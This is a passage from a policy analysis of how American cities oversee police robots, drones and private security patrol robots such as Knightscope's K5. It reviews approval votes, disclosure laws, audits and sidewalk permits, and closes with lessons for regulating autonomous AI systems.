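For Wired's *The Age of the Drone Police Is Here* (2024), Dhruv Mehrotra and Jesse Marx analyzed nearly 10,000 Chula Vista police drone flights. Roughly one in ten had no stated purpose, and the reporters could not connect those flights to a relevant 911 call. Drones also spent more time over poorer neighborhoods. Police can reasonably attribute that difference to where calls come from, but this does not explain the flights with no identified call.

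Video has been much harder to get. Arturo Castañares, a local newspaper publisher, asked for all the drone footage from March 2021. The city refused, arguing that the videos were investigative records, which California's public records law exempts, and a trial judge agreed. In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), a state appeals court held that the exemption did not automatically cover every flight. Police could withhold video from an investigation into a possible crime, but not video from a flight to check on a water leak or a stranded driver, for example. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to sort the videos and consider how much work releasing them would take.

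In Minneapolis, the seven-day rule would have protected bystanders by deleting most drone video, but it would also have given a resident with a complaint only a week to ask for it. Only the video shows whom the camera followed, since a flight log just records where the drone went.

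## Security patrol robots in public and private hands

The Minneapolis council could stop a free drone trial because the city had to sign the contract. A shopping center or landlord can usually deploy a patrol robot without a public vote, even though the robot may steer itself for hours. Much of what the public knows about these robots comes from the few that police departments and one San Francisco charity have tried.

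### How a K5 patrols

The best-known patrol robot is the K5, an egg-shaped machine on wheels made by the Californian company Knightscope. It is a little over five feet tall and weighs about 400 pounds. In 2024, the police auditor in New York City's Department of Investigation listed its equipment as four cameras that cover every direction, an infrared camera, 16 microphones and a loudspeaker. The robot travels at up to three miles an hour, needs smooth ground or a ramp, and drives itself to its charger. It can also read up to 1,200 license plates a minute and detect nearby cell phones, according to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019), though not every owner uses these features.

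The robot follows a patrol path set in advance for each site and does not decide where patrols are needed.

Knightscope's sales page *The Autonomous Security Force* explains what remote staff do. Software first sorts the events the sensors detect and, by the company's account, dismisses about 90 percent of them. It can also play a voice warning before any person has looked. A remote analyst checks the remaining events and may speak through the robot or call for help, and a supervisor decides whether to escalate. This saves guards from watching hours of uneventful footage, but they depend on the software to pick out the events that matter. The company does not say how often the software dismisses an event that mattered.

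### The Times Square trial

New York's police planned a seven-month trial of their K5 robot when they announced it in April 2023, Fortune reported. At the launch on September 22, Mayor Eric Adams said the trial would last two months. It ran for a little over four months, ending by February 2, 2024, according to WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024). The robot patrolled one passageway in the station from midnight to 6 a.m. and stayed off the platforms.

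Adams promoted the robot as a bargain at $9 an hour, with no bathroom or meal breaks, according to *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*, a Harvard law journal commentary. That price did not cover the two officers who, Police1 reported, had to accompany the robot at all times. Each six-hour shift therefore used 12 hours of police time. Adams suggested that the officers were there to deter vandals and promised that the escort would end with the trial.

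The price of the lease is uncertain. Police1 reported that officials originally quoted about $12,250 for seven months, while Audacy's *NYPD robot ends patrol of Times Square subway station* gives the same sum for the four-month run. If Audacy is right, the city paid about $15 for each scheduled hour, not including the officers' wages.

The robot may not have patrolled for all of those hours. A security officer quoted in Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* said he rarely saw it away from its charger. The police auditor asked the department for the trial results and received only a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the robot started work. The auditor therefore could not tell whether police had followed their own rules, and nobody outside the department can tell whether the robot prevented any crime.

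New York police added the K5 to two existing policies under the POST Act and wrote in both that they knew of no health or safety issues, which the auditor found inaccurate. In 2016, a K5 at a Californian shopping center ran into a 16-month-old child. Knightscope called it a "freakish accident" and said the child had run backward into the robot. In 2017, another K5 drove into a fountain in Washington, D.C., after failing to detect some steps. The auditor could not confirm that New York had the same version of the K5, but the robot's weight and its use in a busy station were reason enough to discuss the risk of a collision.

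Riders also received conflicting information about recording. Adams said the robot would not record audio. The police policy stated that the robot kept video and audio for 30 days, and the auditor considered the policy accurate. Adams may have meant that police would not record ordinary conversations, but a rider would have had trouble finding out. The department's own inventory directed readers to a policy on closed-circuit television that did not cover the K5.

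The audit came out in May 2024, about four months after police stopped using the robot. It recommended that police disclose the safety risks if they ever used a K5 again, and police replied that they had no plans to use one. The POST Act produced a useful account of the trial but had little influence on how the trial ran or when it ended.

### The emergency button in Huntington Park

The city council of Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, approved the agreement for its K5 robot in a public vote on November 6, 2018, according to the files listed in MuckRock's *Huntington Park Police Department*. California had not yet passed AB 481. The robot began patrolling Salt Lake Park in June 2019 with the word "POLICE" on its body.

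When a fight broke out there, a visitor named Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button. She told NBC News that it "just kept ringing and ringing" and that a recorded voice told her to step out of the way. The robot then continued along its route, playing music and reminding visitors to keep the park clean. Guebara's companion called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, a woman with a bleeding head left on a stretcher.

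The police chief, Cosme Lozano, explained that the button was not yet connected to his department. Calls went to Knightscope, and only Knightscope could watch the live video. It is unclear why nobody at the company answered. Lozano said police weren't advertising the button because they were still working out their procedures, and they had put up no signs about the robot. But people who see an emergency button on a machine marked "POLICE" will expect it to reach the police.

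The lease cost $60,000 to $70,000 a year, about the salary of one Huntington Park officer. A robot can patrol around the clock, which no single officer can do, but an officer could have broken up the fight. Lozano said crime had fallen in the area the robot patrolled, but he gave no figures. Police had asked Knightscope for footage only when someone vandalized the robot. Some people felt safer, including a snack-bar worker who had to walk to his car after closing at 10:30 p.m.

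Stacy Stephens, a Knightscope executive, told NBC News that people's uncertainty about what the robot can do helps deter crime, because a would-be offender may decide not to take the risk. This is plausible, and probably the best argument against telling the public everything. But Guebara was also uncertain about the robot, and she lost time in an emergency as a result. A city could keep patrol times secret and still post a sign explaining who responds when someone presses the button.

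The council's vote did not prevent the failure, and a stricter approval law might not have either. Someone needed to test the button before the robot went into service to find out who would answer the call.

### A charity's robot on the sidewalk

In early November 2017, the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, began using a K5 in its parking lot and on the sidewalks around its building in the Mission District. The charity's president, Jennifer Scarlett, said staff were dealing with needles, car break-ins and other crime that seemed to come from nearby homeless encampments. The robot cost about $6 an hour, less than half the city's minimum wage, according to the San Francisco Business Times article *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (2017).

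Scarlett said that the encampments disappeared and break-ins fell, though she acknowledged that the robot might not have been the cause. KTVU's *SF SPCA's robot security scaled back after criticism* reported that there was still at least one tent across the street, where the robot did not go. The robot may therefore have moved people a short distance without reducing homelessness or crime in the neighborhood. In a statement quoted by the local website Broke-Ass Stuart, Knightscope denied that its robot was there to clear away homeless people. Scarlett's comments make it hard to separate the robot's security purpose from its effect on encampments, since she said she found the robot much easier to walk around than an encampment.

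Fran Taylor, a local resident, met the robot while walking her dog. The dog lunged and barked, Taylor shouted, and the robot stopped about ten feet away. She complained to the charity and copied the mayor and supervisors. On December 1, the city's public works department told the charity that the robot was operating on public land without approval. The charity faced a penalty of up to $1,000 a day unless it got a permit or kept the robot off the sidewalk.

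San Francisco was about to pass a law on sidewalk robots, but it would not have helped Taylor. The text published by the Board of Supervisors requires permits for "Autonomous Delivery Devices", and security robots do not make deliveries. The city relied instead on its older, general power over public sidewalks, which worked because it applied regardless of the robot's purpose.

One resident's complaint and a permit rule were enough to make the charity take the robot off the sidewalk. The story then spread, and by December 16 the charity had announced that it would stop using the robot altogether, saying it had received "hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism", according to Morris (2017), in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*. This wider outcry ended the parking lot patrols, to which the city had no objection. If the charity had obtained a permit and withstood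 the criticism, it could have continued filming homeless people from its own land.

### How many are running now

Nobody seems to know how many private patrol robots there are. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet, found at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended (404 Media and Proof News, *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, 2026). The true number must be higher, since Knightscope alone had developed more than 70 robots by 2019. Knightscope now advertises 434 clients in 42 states, but that figure doesn't show how many have a robot, because the company also sells emergency call towers and other fixed devices.

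The table lists four recent deployments that ended. The Dublin details come from *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026), and the others come from 404 Media.

| Place | In use | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio International Airport | One month in 2024 | Trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way |
| Police-run garage patrol, Dublin, Ohio | July 2025 to May 2026 | Did not fully meet the city's needs |
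| Downtown parking garage, Salem, Oregon | Three months, to April 2026 | No further funding |
| Private mixed-use campus, Tempe, Arizona | Gone by March 2026 | None given |

Dublin expected to have spent $67,548 after a refund for a second robot it never used. In nearly ten months, its K5 identified no crimes and contributed to no tickets or arrests. This is a poor result, but it doesn't show whether the robot deterred crime, because a robot that deterred every thief would also produce no arrests. To measure deterrence, the city would have needed to compare crime in the garage with crime in a similar garage without a robot. In Salem, complaints about the city's garage were "drastically down" after the robots left, but police could not tell whether to credit the robots or new traffic-calming devices.

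The three public operators explained their decisions when reporters asked, but the owner of the Tempe campus did not respond and had no duty to. Some private owners are still buying security robots. Boston Dynamics' robot dogs patrolled two World Cup stadiums in 2026. Knightscope has bought a company that supplies human guards and now sells guards and robots together.

### What private owners escape

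Neither AB 481 nor a surveillance ordinance binds private owners. New York's POST Act, for example, covers only equipment operated "by or at the direction of" the police. If a landlord uses the same K5 to patrol a housing complex, it can record license plates and residents' comings and goings with no impact report, hearing or annual review. Tenants can't avoid a robot outside their front door as easily as shoppers can go to another store.

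The argument for leaving private owners of security robots alone is fair, but it weakens once police start using the video. Private owners can't arrest people, they have had security cameras for decades, and a council that voted on every store camera would have little time for other work. But Knightscope lists "law enforcement engagement" as the last stage of its service and promises evidence fit for an investigation. Police could then benefit from a robot that no council had approved for them.

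Some surveillance laws cover police use of private footage. San Francisco's supervisors, for example, passed a policy in 2024 on police use of privately owned cameras. Such a law limits what police do with the video but leaves the owner free to keep collecting it. New York's wording may not cover even police use. If a landlord volunteers the footage, police have not operated or directed the robot, although they might still need a policy for the system they use to receive or store the video.

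### Permits, licenses and privacy law

In Issues in Science and Technology's *Make Room for Robots* (2026), Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews argue that cities should start with the rules that already govern the space a robot occupies. On a sidewalk, a city can require a permit, insurance and wheelchair access. Los Angeles already sets speed limits and weight caps for delivery robots and makes their operators share data. San Jose planned yearly permits for delivery robots, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. A city can refuse to renew a yearly permit. To cover a K5, though, the rules would have to apply to any sidewalk robot, unlike San Francisco's delivery law.

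Sidewalk permits don't cover malls, lobbies and private parking lots, where most security robots probably work. Moe and Andrews note that product-safety and liability law applies inside private buildings. Someone injured by a robot can get compensation under those laws, but they do little to restrict a robot that records everyone who passes and injures no one.

Licensing could extend to private land because it applies to a security business wherever it operates. It now mostly covers people. CalMatters' *SB 1356* (2026) reproduces California rules that require guards employed directly by a company to register and renew their registration every two years. In August 2026, ten members of the Boston City Council proposed *An Ordinance Establishing Minimum Training Requirements for Unarmed Security Guards* (2026). Since training rules make no sense for a robot, a city or state could instead apply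 them to the remote analyst who watches its video and decides whether to call the police. It could also require the company to test emergency buttons and report collisions. Some cities would first need their state's permission.

Privacy law has the advantage of applying to the data no matter who owns the robot. Moe and Andrews point to existing laws on biometric information and storefront cameras as models. A biometric law could restrict a landlord's use of face recognition, but it would not normally cover license plates or ordinary video. When a city is the customer, it can write limits on data into the contract and require the vendor to report incidents and disclose how many people supervise the robots.

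### Bills on armed robots

No American city or state appears to have adopted a rule in 2025 or 2026 specifically for private security patrol robots. The nearest proposal is a Massachusetts bill, H.5444, which would apply to private owners as well as police. It would ban armed robots and make it illegal to use any robot to threaten a crime, or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone, according to Winchester News' *Rep. Michael S. Day helps pass civil rights and technology bill* (2026). Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reported that violators would face at least 18 months in prison. People harmed by a violation could also sue, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026).

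The state House passed the bill 155–1 in May, and Boston Dynamics supported the Senate version. The bill then apparently stalled. The legislature's formal session ended on July 31, and in early September LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) showed no action since May 21. A California bill against operating armed robots had been in committee since March 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 93* (2025). The proposal in New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026) would apply only to the police.

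Legislators can restrict weapons on robots more easily than cameras, partly because the leading manufacturers also oppose arming their robots. But the K5s in New York, Huntington Park and San Francisco were all unarmed, and the disputes were about recording, safety, an unanswered call and who may use a sidewalk. The Massachusetts bill would let a landlord run an ordinary K5 patrol, as long as the robot wasn't used to threaten, harass or restrain someone.

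## Which mechanisms worked and which failed

City officials had the most influence over police robots and drones when police needed their approval before acting, but they usually gave it. The table lists the main cases and the mechanism that most influenced each outcome.

| City | Mechanism | Immediate result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | General law on deadly force | Police killed a gunman with a robot; grand jury declined to charge officers | The grand jury's decision created no rule for robots |
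| Oakland, robots | Civilian commission, with a required council vote to follow | Ban on live rounds | Ban still in the posted policy |
| Oakland, plate cameras | Advisory privacy commission | Council overruled it 7–1 | Old cameras running; new contract unsigned in August |
| San Francisco, lethal robots | Required vote, plus protest | Approval, then a ban a week later | Ban in force |
| San Francisco, drones | Ballot measure; required vote under AB 481 | Police bought six drones before the vote | Large and growing program |
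| New York | Disclosure law, auditor, protest | Robot dog gone in 2021, back in 2023 | Published robot policy; still no council vote |
| Los Angeles | Council vote on a gift | Accepted 8–4 with conditions | Robot kept; reports less frequent |
| San Diego | Council vote on a gift | Accepted with no votes against | Approved in July 2026 |
| Seattle | Surveillance ordinance; council vote on a grant | Grant approved without discussion of the robot | Robot in service, second one planned; no police drones |
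| Minneapolis | Council vote on a contract | 6–6 tie stopped a free drone trial | Older drones still flying |
| St. Paul | Council vote on a grant | Council withdrew the request | Three drone docks still operating |
| San Francisco, charity's patrol robot | Sidewalk permit rule, then public anger | Charity gave up the robot | Private land still outside the permit rule |

The three tests for each mechanism are whether it changed what police could do, whether the change lasted, and whether it would have worked without a public outcry.

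### Votes rarely end in refusal

Required votes produced some of the clearest changes, including San Francisco's ban on lethal robots and the end of the Minneapolis drone trial. The San Francisco ban has lasted almost four years, but the board adopted it only after a week of protest. Councils in Los Angeles, San Diego and Seattle could also have refused the equipment but approved it.

Refusals are just as rare outside the famous disputes. The best count comes from *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet that campaigners used to argue for a similar law in Portland, Oregon. It covers the seven Californian jurisdictions that had surveillance ordinances by January 2022. Their governing bodies had permanently rejected one proposal and had never ordered a department to stop using equipment it already owned. Santa Clara County had introduced policies covering more than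 130 types of technology, and the other six averaged about ten policies each, so there was one refusal in very roughly 190 cases.

Amendments are much more common. According to the fact sheet, comments from residents and outside experts usually led to several changes before approval, though it doesn't give their number or importance. Fidler found from the ordinances and public records that three of the 14 places she studied, Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis, had required revisions to police policies. Most of the laws were only a few years old, so the number may have risen since 2020. Councils have also amended policies under AB 481. Santa Cruz's council told police to add their standard-issue assault rifles to the regulated list, according to the American Friends Service Committee's *California Law Enforcement Agencies in Violation of State Law on Military Equipment*. Oakland's rule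 on armed robots is similar to these amendments, because police kept their robots but lost one possible use of them.

The police chief of Davis, quoted in the fact sheet, said his council had approved most of what he asked for. He thought the real goal was to disclose what technology police had and, by default, what they didn't have. If that is the goal, a low refusal rate isn't a failure. But most of these laws also ask a council to judge whether a technology's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and a council that almost never refuses a request may not be making that judgment.

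Campaigners from the American Friends Service Committee followed AB 481 votes around California. In an article for the ACLU of Northern California, they wrote that without organized opposition, most elected officials avoid limiting police, in conservative and liberal areas alike. Organizers have an interest in believing that organizing matters, but these campaigners also supported AB 481, so they had little reason to exaggerate how passive councils were under it. On the third test, a required vote seems to work mainly by giving opponents a date and a place to object.

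### Disclosure without a vote

New York's POST Act did little on the first test for years, because police could publish a vague policy and keep using the technology. In *Above the Law*, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project compared the department's final 2021 policies with its earlier drafts and with documents from three cities with stricter laws. Only two of the New York policies, on body cameras and gunshot detectors, named a vendor, and none gave a make or model. Seattle's police had published vendors and models, Berkeley's had named each vendor that would receive data, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had listed its vendors and the outside organizations that received data.

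The comparison shows that a police department can disclose much more than New York's did. It is weaker evidence of what departments usually disclose, because the project picked a few good examples rather than scoring every city. Still, the three stricter cities all require council approval as well as disclosure, which gives their police a reason to answer the council's questions, while New York's police could ignore comments without consequence.

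The project also checked whether public comments had changed the New York policies. Police added details on how long they keep data but did not change a word of their text on unequal racial effects. Most of the other changes were minor. For most technologies, the only new rule was that officers must use them "for legitimate law enforcement purposes".

New York's disclosures improved only after an auditor documented the gaps and the council amended the law. This took from 2022 to 2026, but the law now requires the better disclosures, and the change did not depend on a protest about a particular robot.

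### Commissions work better on conditions than on refusals

Oakland's Police Commission does best on the third test because it won the ban on live rounds without an outcry. But the ban depended on a member asking whether a live round would fit, and a commission with the same powers but less curious members might have approved the original wording.

The city's Privacy Advisory Commission has usually influenced the conditions on which technologies are approved. Joe DeVries, a city official who worked with it, told Cities Today that the commission had approved almost every technology put before it, with certain conditions. Its review can also help departments. A transportation manager quoted in the fact sheet said that the commission's feedback had caught things his staff overlooked and helped their proposals "sail through the City Council". When the commission advised against the license-plate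 cameras in 2025, the council approved them anyway.

Fidler's full paper, *Local Police Surveillance* (2020), found that adding a commission sped up reviews in some places and delayed them in others. In Berkeley, the first review of a new technology nearly ended without a decision, but pressure from elected officials helped move it along.

### What AB 481 reports leave out

Annual reports are the main way a Californian council can learn whether police followed an approved policy. Lindsay-Poland and Tu's website review found that few agencies had posted every report. Ten of the 108 local agencies had no visible equipment policy, and four police departments had posted "annual reports" that listed equipment but not how it was used. San Jose's police had posted nothing since their first report in 2022. The California Highway Patrol, which the review covered separately, kept its AB 481 page in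 a section on COVID-19 and had posted no policy there.

The reviewers measured compliance crudely, by counting documents on websites. Their list of 16 police departments with complete postings includes Carlsbad, which is also one of the four whose reports were only inventories. The list also includes Los Angeles, but the Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that the city's police were not fully complying with AB 481. They did not effectively track equipment such as grenades and tear gas, or explain when, why and how they had used military equipment.

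The reviewers listed Sacramento's police as missing a report for 2022, but the Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Sacramento Police Department’s Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (2025) found that the department complied with the law. The disagreement may be only about dates, since one Sacramento report covers May 2022 to April 2023.

The Sacramento audit was more thorough. The auditors interviewed staff, watched an inventory count, compared documents from ten large agencies and tried to match 46 types of equipment to purchase invoices. Police leaders had requested the audit after finding mistakes in their own inventory. The auditors still wanted more time for public review, clearer data on why officers used equipment, and central tracking of the department's equipment. A department can therefore comply with AB 481 without giving its council much useful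 information.

Policies are often vague about when police may use equipment. The American Friends Service Committee (2022) found "significant non-compliance" on this point in the first policies that departments proposed. Many departments focused instead on who could authorize the equipment, as San Francisco's supervisors did when they named three officials who could approve a killing by robot. The American Friends Service Committee's *AFSC Report and Call for AB 481 Compliance* also describes dozens of sheriffs who failed to report thousands of assault rifles.

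Self-reports thus do poorly on the first test. Their best result in these cases came when a San Francisco supervisor asked why the police report was late, and his questions led police to admit that they had bought drones without approval.

### San Diego's backlog

San Diego passed one of the country's most demanding surveillance laws and soon weakened it. In 2016 the city began installing "smart streetlights" to save energy and study traffic. The lights had cameras, and police used the footage in investigations without the public's knowledge. After protests, the mayor had the lights switched off, and in August 2022 the council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. For each technology, a department had to write an impact report and a use policy, hold community meetings, get a recommendation from a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board and win the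 council's approval. Departments had one year to complete this process for all the surveillance technology they already used.

The city had been warned about the workload. The San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022) cited a preliminary list of about 400 technologies, more than half of them in the police department. To finish in a year, the city would have had to approve nearly eight a week. The list probably included duplicates and exempt items, but the law's definition of surveillance technology also covered software and even the data or analysis that a technology produced. The city attorney found no other jurisdiction with a definition that broad.

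By January 2024 the San Diego police had written reports on more than 70 technologies and sent about two dozen to the privacy board. The council had approved only a handful of items, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). Other departments were further behind. A new list of more than 300 technologies included Google Maps and software for email newsletters.

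The council changed the law twice. In the summer of 2023 it voted unanimously to give departments three more years, StateScoop reported. On January 23, 2024, it voted 6–2 to exempt many everyday tools, along with police databases and fixed security cameras. The mayor's office argued that the law covered too much and interfered with city operations. A member of the coalition that had helped write the law called the changes a "wrecking ball", according to Government Technology.

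The mayor was right about Google Maps. A council has no good reason to hold hearings on newsletter software, and they take time away from drones and cameras. But that argument doesn't justify exempting police databases. One of them, a regional network that U.S. Customs and Border Protection can access, contains arrest records, photographs and notes from police interviews. During the meeting, the council also exempted software that police use to analyze data from sources it had already approved or exempted. Council president Sean Elo-Rivera objected to "software that supercharges the technology that has been approved". This exemption could matter a great deal because new software can turn an ordinary camera network into a way to follow people.

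The budget analyst had suggested smaller fixes in 2022, such as combining community meetings and waiving annual reports for tools that don't affect civil rights. Santa Clara County's experience also suggests a large review can be manageable. According to the fact sheet, no department there had asked for more staff or for relief from the law, and a formal review in 2018 led only to minor edits.

The remaining parts of the San Diego process work much as they did before. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) describes community meetings, an impact report, up to 90 days with the privacy board, and votes by a committee and the full council. The exemptions also do not affect AB 481, a state law that requires the council's continued approval for military equipment. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Military Equipment Report 2025* (2025) lists 15 kinds of drone and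 two tracked robots, all of which need that approval.

The law changed how the city approved the streetlight cameras that had prompted it, but the city still brought them back, with new safeguards. In June 2026, four council members tried to cancel the $2 million-a-year contract for them but fell one vote short, Voice of San Diego (2026) reported.

### Ballot measures and protest

San Francisco's Proposition E easily passes the first two tests because it freed police from most advance approval of surveillance technology and is still in force. Unlike most of the controls here, it loosened oversight, which shows that a ballot measure is a powerful tool for whichever side can win a campaign. Ordinary legislation may loosen the rules further. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reported in July that the supervisors were due to consider a large bill with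 a provision that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology. A clause in a long bill may get much less attention than a ballot measure.

Protest often worked quickly, but its effects lasted only when officials wrote them into law. Protesters in New York got rid of the robot dog in 2021, but the next mayor brought it back. Protesters in San Francisco won a ban that police can't lift by themselves. Several of the procedures also began with protest. Oakland set up its privacy commission after a campaign against a city surveillance center, according to the Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance*. New York's council first considered the POST Act in 2017 but didn't pass it until 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. So a procedure that seems to work without protest may exist only because of an earlier protest.

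### Does review cost police too much?

Police object that advance review delays useful tools and reveals tactics. Both harms are possible. A bomb squad that waits six months for a better robot may have to send a technician toward a device in the meantime, and a gunman who knows what a robot can't do may plan around it. New York police made the second argument in 2017, when, according to *Above the Law*, a senior police lawyer predicted that a magazine linked to al-Qaeda would print the department's disclosures.

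The evidence on delay is mixed. San Diego had a backlog, but it mostly concerned technology that departments already had, and the council extended the deadline before they had to stop using it. New technology does have to wait for approval, and Seattle's police gave the months-long process as a reason for not planning to buy drones. If drones would save lives there, the delay does harm that none of these studies measured.

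Staff costs look modest. San Diego's budget analyst thought the police department and the city attorney's office might each need one or two more people, at $100,000 to $150,000 per position. The city had also budgeted $162,000 for a program manager. Together these come to less than $800,000 a year, well under half the price of the streetlight contract. The analyst's estimate was preliminary and left out consultants, lawsuits and the cost of replacing any tool the council refused. The analyst warned that replacement costs could be significant, but councils have hardly ever refused a tool.

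As for tactics, Seattle published makes and models, and none of these studies identifies a crime that such disclosure made easier. However, the studies did not examine that question, and police might prefer not to publicize an example. A city can at least tell residents what a robot can do, such as record thermal images, without revealing where police will send it tonight. San Diego's lawyers drafted a similar compromise for computer security, under which the public reports would omit sensitive details and the council would be briefed on the risks in private.

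### Why success is hard to measure

The best-known cases are a poor sample because they usually became known through a public outcry. Several of the disputes in the table ended with police losing something they wanted, but the Californian fact sheet found one permanent rejection in more than five years. Visible equipment also gets more public attention. Fidler's full paper notes that 26 states had passed laws on government drones by 2017, but only six had regulated police use of Stingray phone trackers. Robot dogs are among the most visible police equipment, so their history probably overstates how closely the public watches other police equipment.

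Comparing cities that have an ordinance with cities that don't is also risky. In an article for Lawfare, Liu and Fidler found that proposed ordinances tended to stall where strong mayors objected or where lawmakers had close ties to the police. Cities that passed one may already have been more willing to restrain their police, so their better record may owe as much to local politics as to the law. A good way to separate the two would be to compare places where an ordinance barely passed with places where it barely failed. But Fidler found that unsuccessful ordinances usually never reach a formal vote, which leaves few close cases to study.

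Withdrawn proposals cause the opposite error by hiding successes. Oakland's police gave up the idea of an armed robot before the council had voted on it, and Seattle's police never asked for drones. But we can't credit the law every time a department doesn't ask for something, since the department may never have wanted it. Researchers could learn more from draft policies, abandoned grant applications and internal emails, such as the San Francisco police email about waiting until after the election.

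A lack of complaints is no better as a measure. The fact sheet reports three lawsuits and no disciplinary action arising from a complaint in the seven Californian jurisdictions, and infers that staff were following the rules. They may have been, but San Francisco's drone purchase later showed that police can break a similar law without any apparent penalty.

Proposition E was a serious defeat if these controls are meant to restrain the police, but not if they are meant to let the public decide, because voters did decide. By that second standard, San Diego's council was also entitled to amend its own law in an open meeting. The purchase of the six drones was a failure by either standard, because police acted before the elected board had decided. Seattle's unanimous vote is harder to classify. The council never discussed the robot dog it was paying for, so the vote was in some ways a weaker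 example of democratic control than a ballot measure that took power away from a council.

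## What the cases suggest for autonomous systems

American cities have spent ten years deciding what police may do with robots, and several writers have looked to them for lessons about AI. But most of the robots moved only when a person steered them, so lessons from them may not apply to software that acts on its own.

### Who makes the comparison, and who resists it

The law professor Elizabeth Joh wrote *Policing Police Robots* (2016) soon after the Dallas killing. She acknowledged that the Dallas robot could not make independent decisions, but she expected later police robots to use AI and to be capable of force. Her best argument is that keeping a human "in the loop" may mean little if an officer must approve a robot's decision but can't tell how the robot reached it. This applies equally to AI software without a body.

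*Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (Asaro 2016) considers the ethics of designing robots that use violent force on people. A related paper by Asaro, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, asks whether robots could meet the legal and moral requirements for police use of force, or whether the law might have to change. The American cases offer almost no evidence on this question, because in every dispute over force, a person would have decided whether to use it.

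Pusic and Garon connect robot dogs to AI surveillance because the dogs move on their own and carry cameras and microphones. They recommend more local surveillance ordinances, a federal law on acceptable uses and a ban on armed robot dogs. Their clearest example of a robot controlling the public comes from Shanghai, where robot dogs broadcast orders to stay inside during the 2022 lockdown. The connection is looser in American cities because the software that keeps Spot upright doesn't identify anyone, though a police department could add software that does.

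Others think the comparison is misleading. Paul Scharre, who helped write the American policy on autonomous weapons, said in *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force* (Shapiro and Scott, 2022) that people still control police robots, and that police exist to protect citizens while soldiers fight an enemy. A legal expert interviewed for the University of Virginia's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime* found it hard to imagine that police would or legally could let a robot decide when to use force. These are good reasons not to treat San Francisco's vote as a vote on autonomous weapons. They matter less for surveillance, where patrol robots and drones already do much of the work themselves. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) describes autonomy as a spectrum on which one robot can sit at different points for different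 tasks.

The Hill's *How 'Killer Robots' Can Help Us Learn from Mistakes* (2023) draws lessons for AI policy from San Francisco, Oakland and Dallas, and names moving too quickly as the main mistake. San Francisco fits this poorly, because the supervisors had the policy for six months before the first vote. The problem there was that few people were paying attention.

### Approval before purchase

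One reason to review a technology before police buy it is that the council has more bargaining power while police still need its approval. After the purchase, the city has spent the money, officers rely on the tool, and a refusal means taking it away. Early review does assume that a council can know enough in advance to judge the technology.

The cases support the point about bargaining power. Oakland's police gave up live rounds when they needed approval for the rest of their robot policy, while San Francisco's supervisors approved drones that police had been flying for months. Joh saw the same pattern in the spread of body cameras after 2014 and summed it up as "use first, regulate later".

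It is less clear that councils know enough before they approve a system. Much of the early evidence comes from the seller. Isaacs and colleagues cite, for example, Knightscope's unsubstantiated claim that its robots cut crime reports in Huntington Park by 46 percent. AI software is even harder to judge in advance because its performance can depend on local data and on how employees use it. A trial helps only if someone measures the results, and New York apparently did not do so in its Times Square trial. A council would do better to approve a new system for a limited time, decide at the start what evidence it wants, and require another vote to keep using it.

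A city may also start using AI software without buying it. An employee can open a free account, or a vendor can add an AI feature to a program the city already owns. A rule that applies only to purchases would cover neither. AB 481 and the ACLU's model law avoid part of this problem by requiring approval for new uses of existing equipment, but someone still has to notice that a new use has begun.

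### Rules for uses and capabilities

It seems better to regulate what a machine does than to regulate devices by name, because device names go out of date and the same device can do harmless and harmful things. The Policing Project's *Accountability* recommends that regulations list authorized uses in detail and stop police from reusing the data for anything else. A New York City bill praised in Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) would have barred police from using a robot in any way "substantially likely" to kill or seriously injure someone. Such a rule would have covered the use of the bomb-disposal robot in Dallas.

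After Dallas, the Cato Institute questioned whether new devices need special rules, and urged policymakers to make encounters with police safer and less frequent. Its doubt about special rules makes sense where a general rule already covers the harm, but general rules can rest on assumptions about people that don't fit machines. Isaacs and colleagues point out that the rule letting police frisk a person they have stopped exists to protect the officer, and a robot needs no such protection. They call the mistake of applying such rules to machines the "human analogue trap".

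Rules about uses can also miss things, as San Francisco's permit law for delivery robots missed a charity's security robot on the same sidewalks.

Isaacs and colleagues want narrow definitions of police robots. They argue that obsolescence, which most lawmakers try to avoid when writing technology laws, can be useful here. If a new robot falls outside the old definition, police have to return to the elected body for permission.

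Local democratic control works only when police may not use anything the council hasn't authorized. When a law instead lists what police may not do, a narrow definition leaves out new machines. Oakland's ban on live rounds, for example, doesn't cover autonomous robots. Policies that don't address a machine at all cause a similar problem. Fortune (2022) reported that many Californian policies were vague about armed robots, and John Lindsay-Poland of the American Friends Service Committee warned that some departments might assume they had permission.

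This suggests that rules for AI should have narrow permissions and broad prohibitions. A city might permit one version of a program for one task, and separately forbid police to use any software to identify people at a protest. Product names are still useful in permissions because an auditor can check a model number against an invoice much more easily than they can check a "capability".

### When an upgrade needs a new vote

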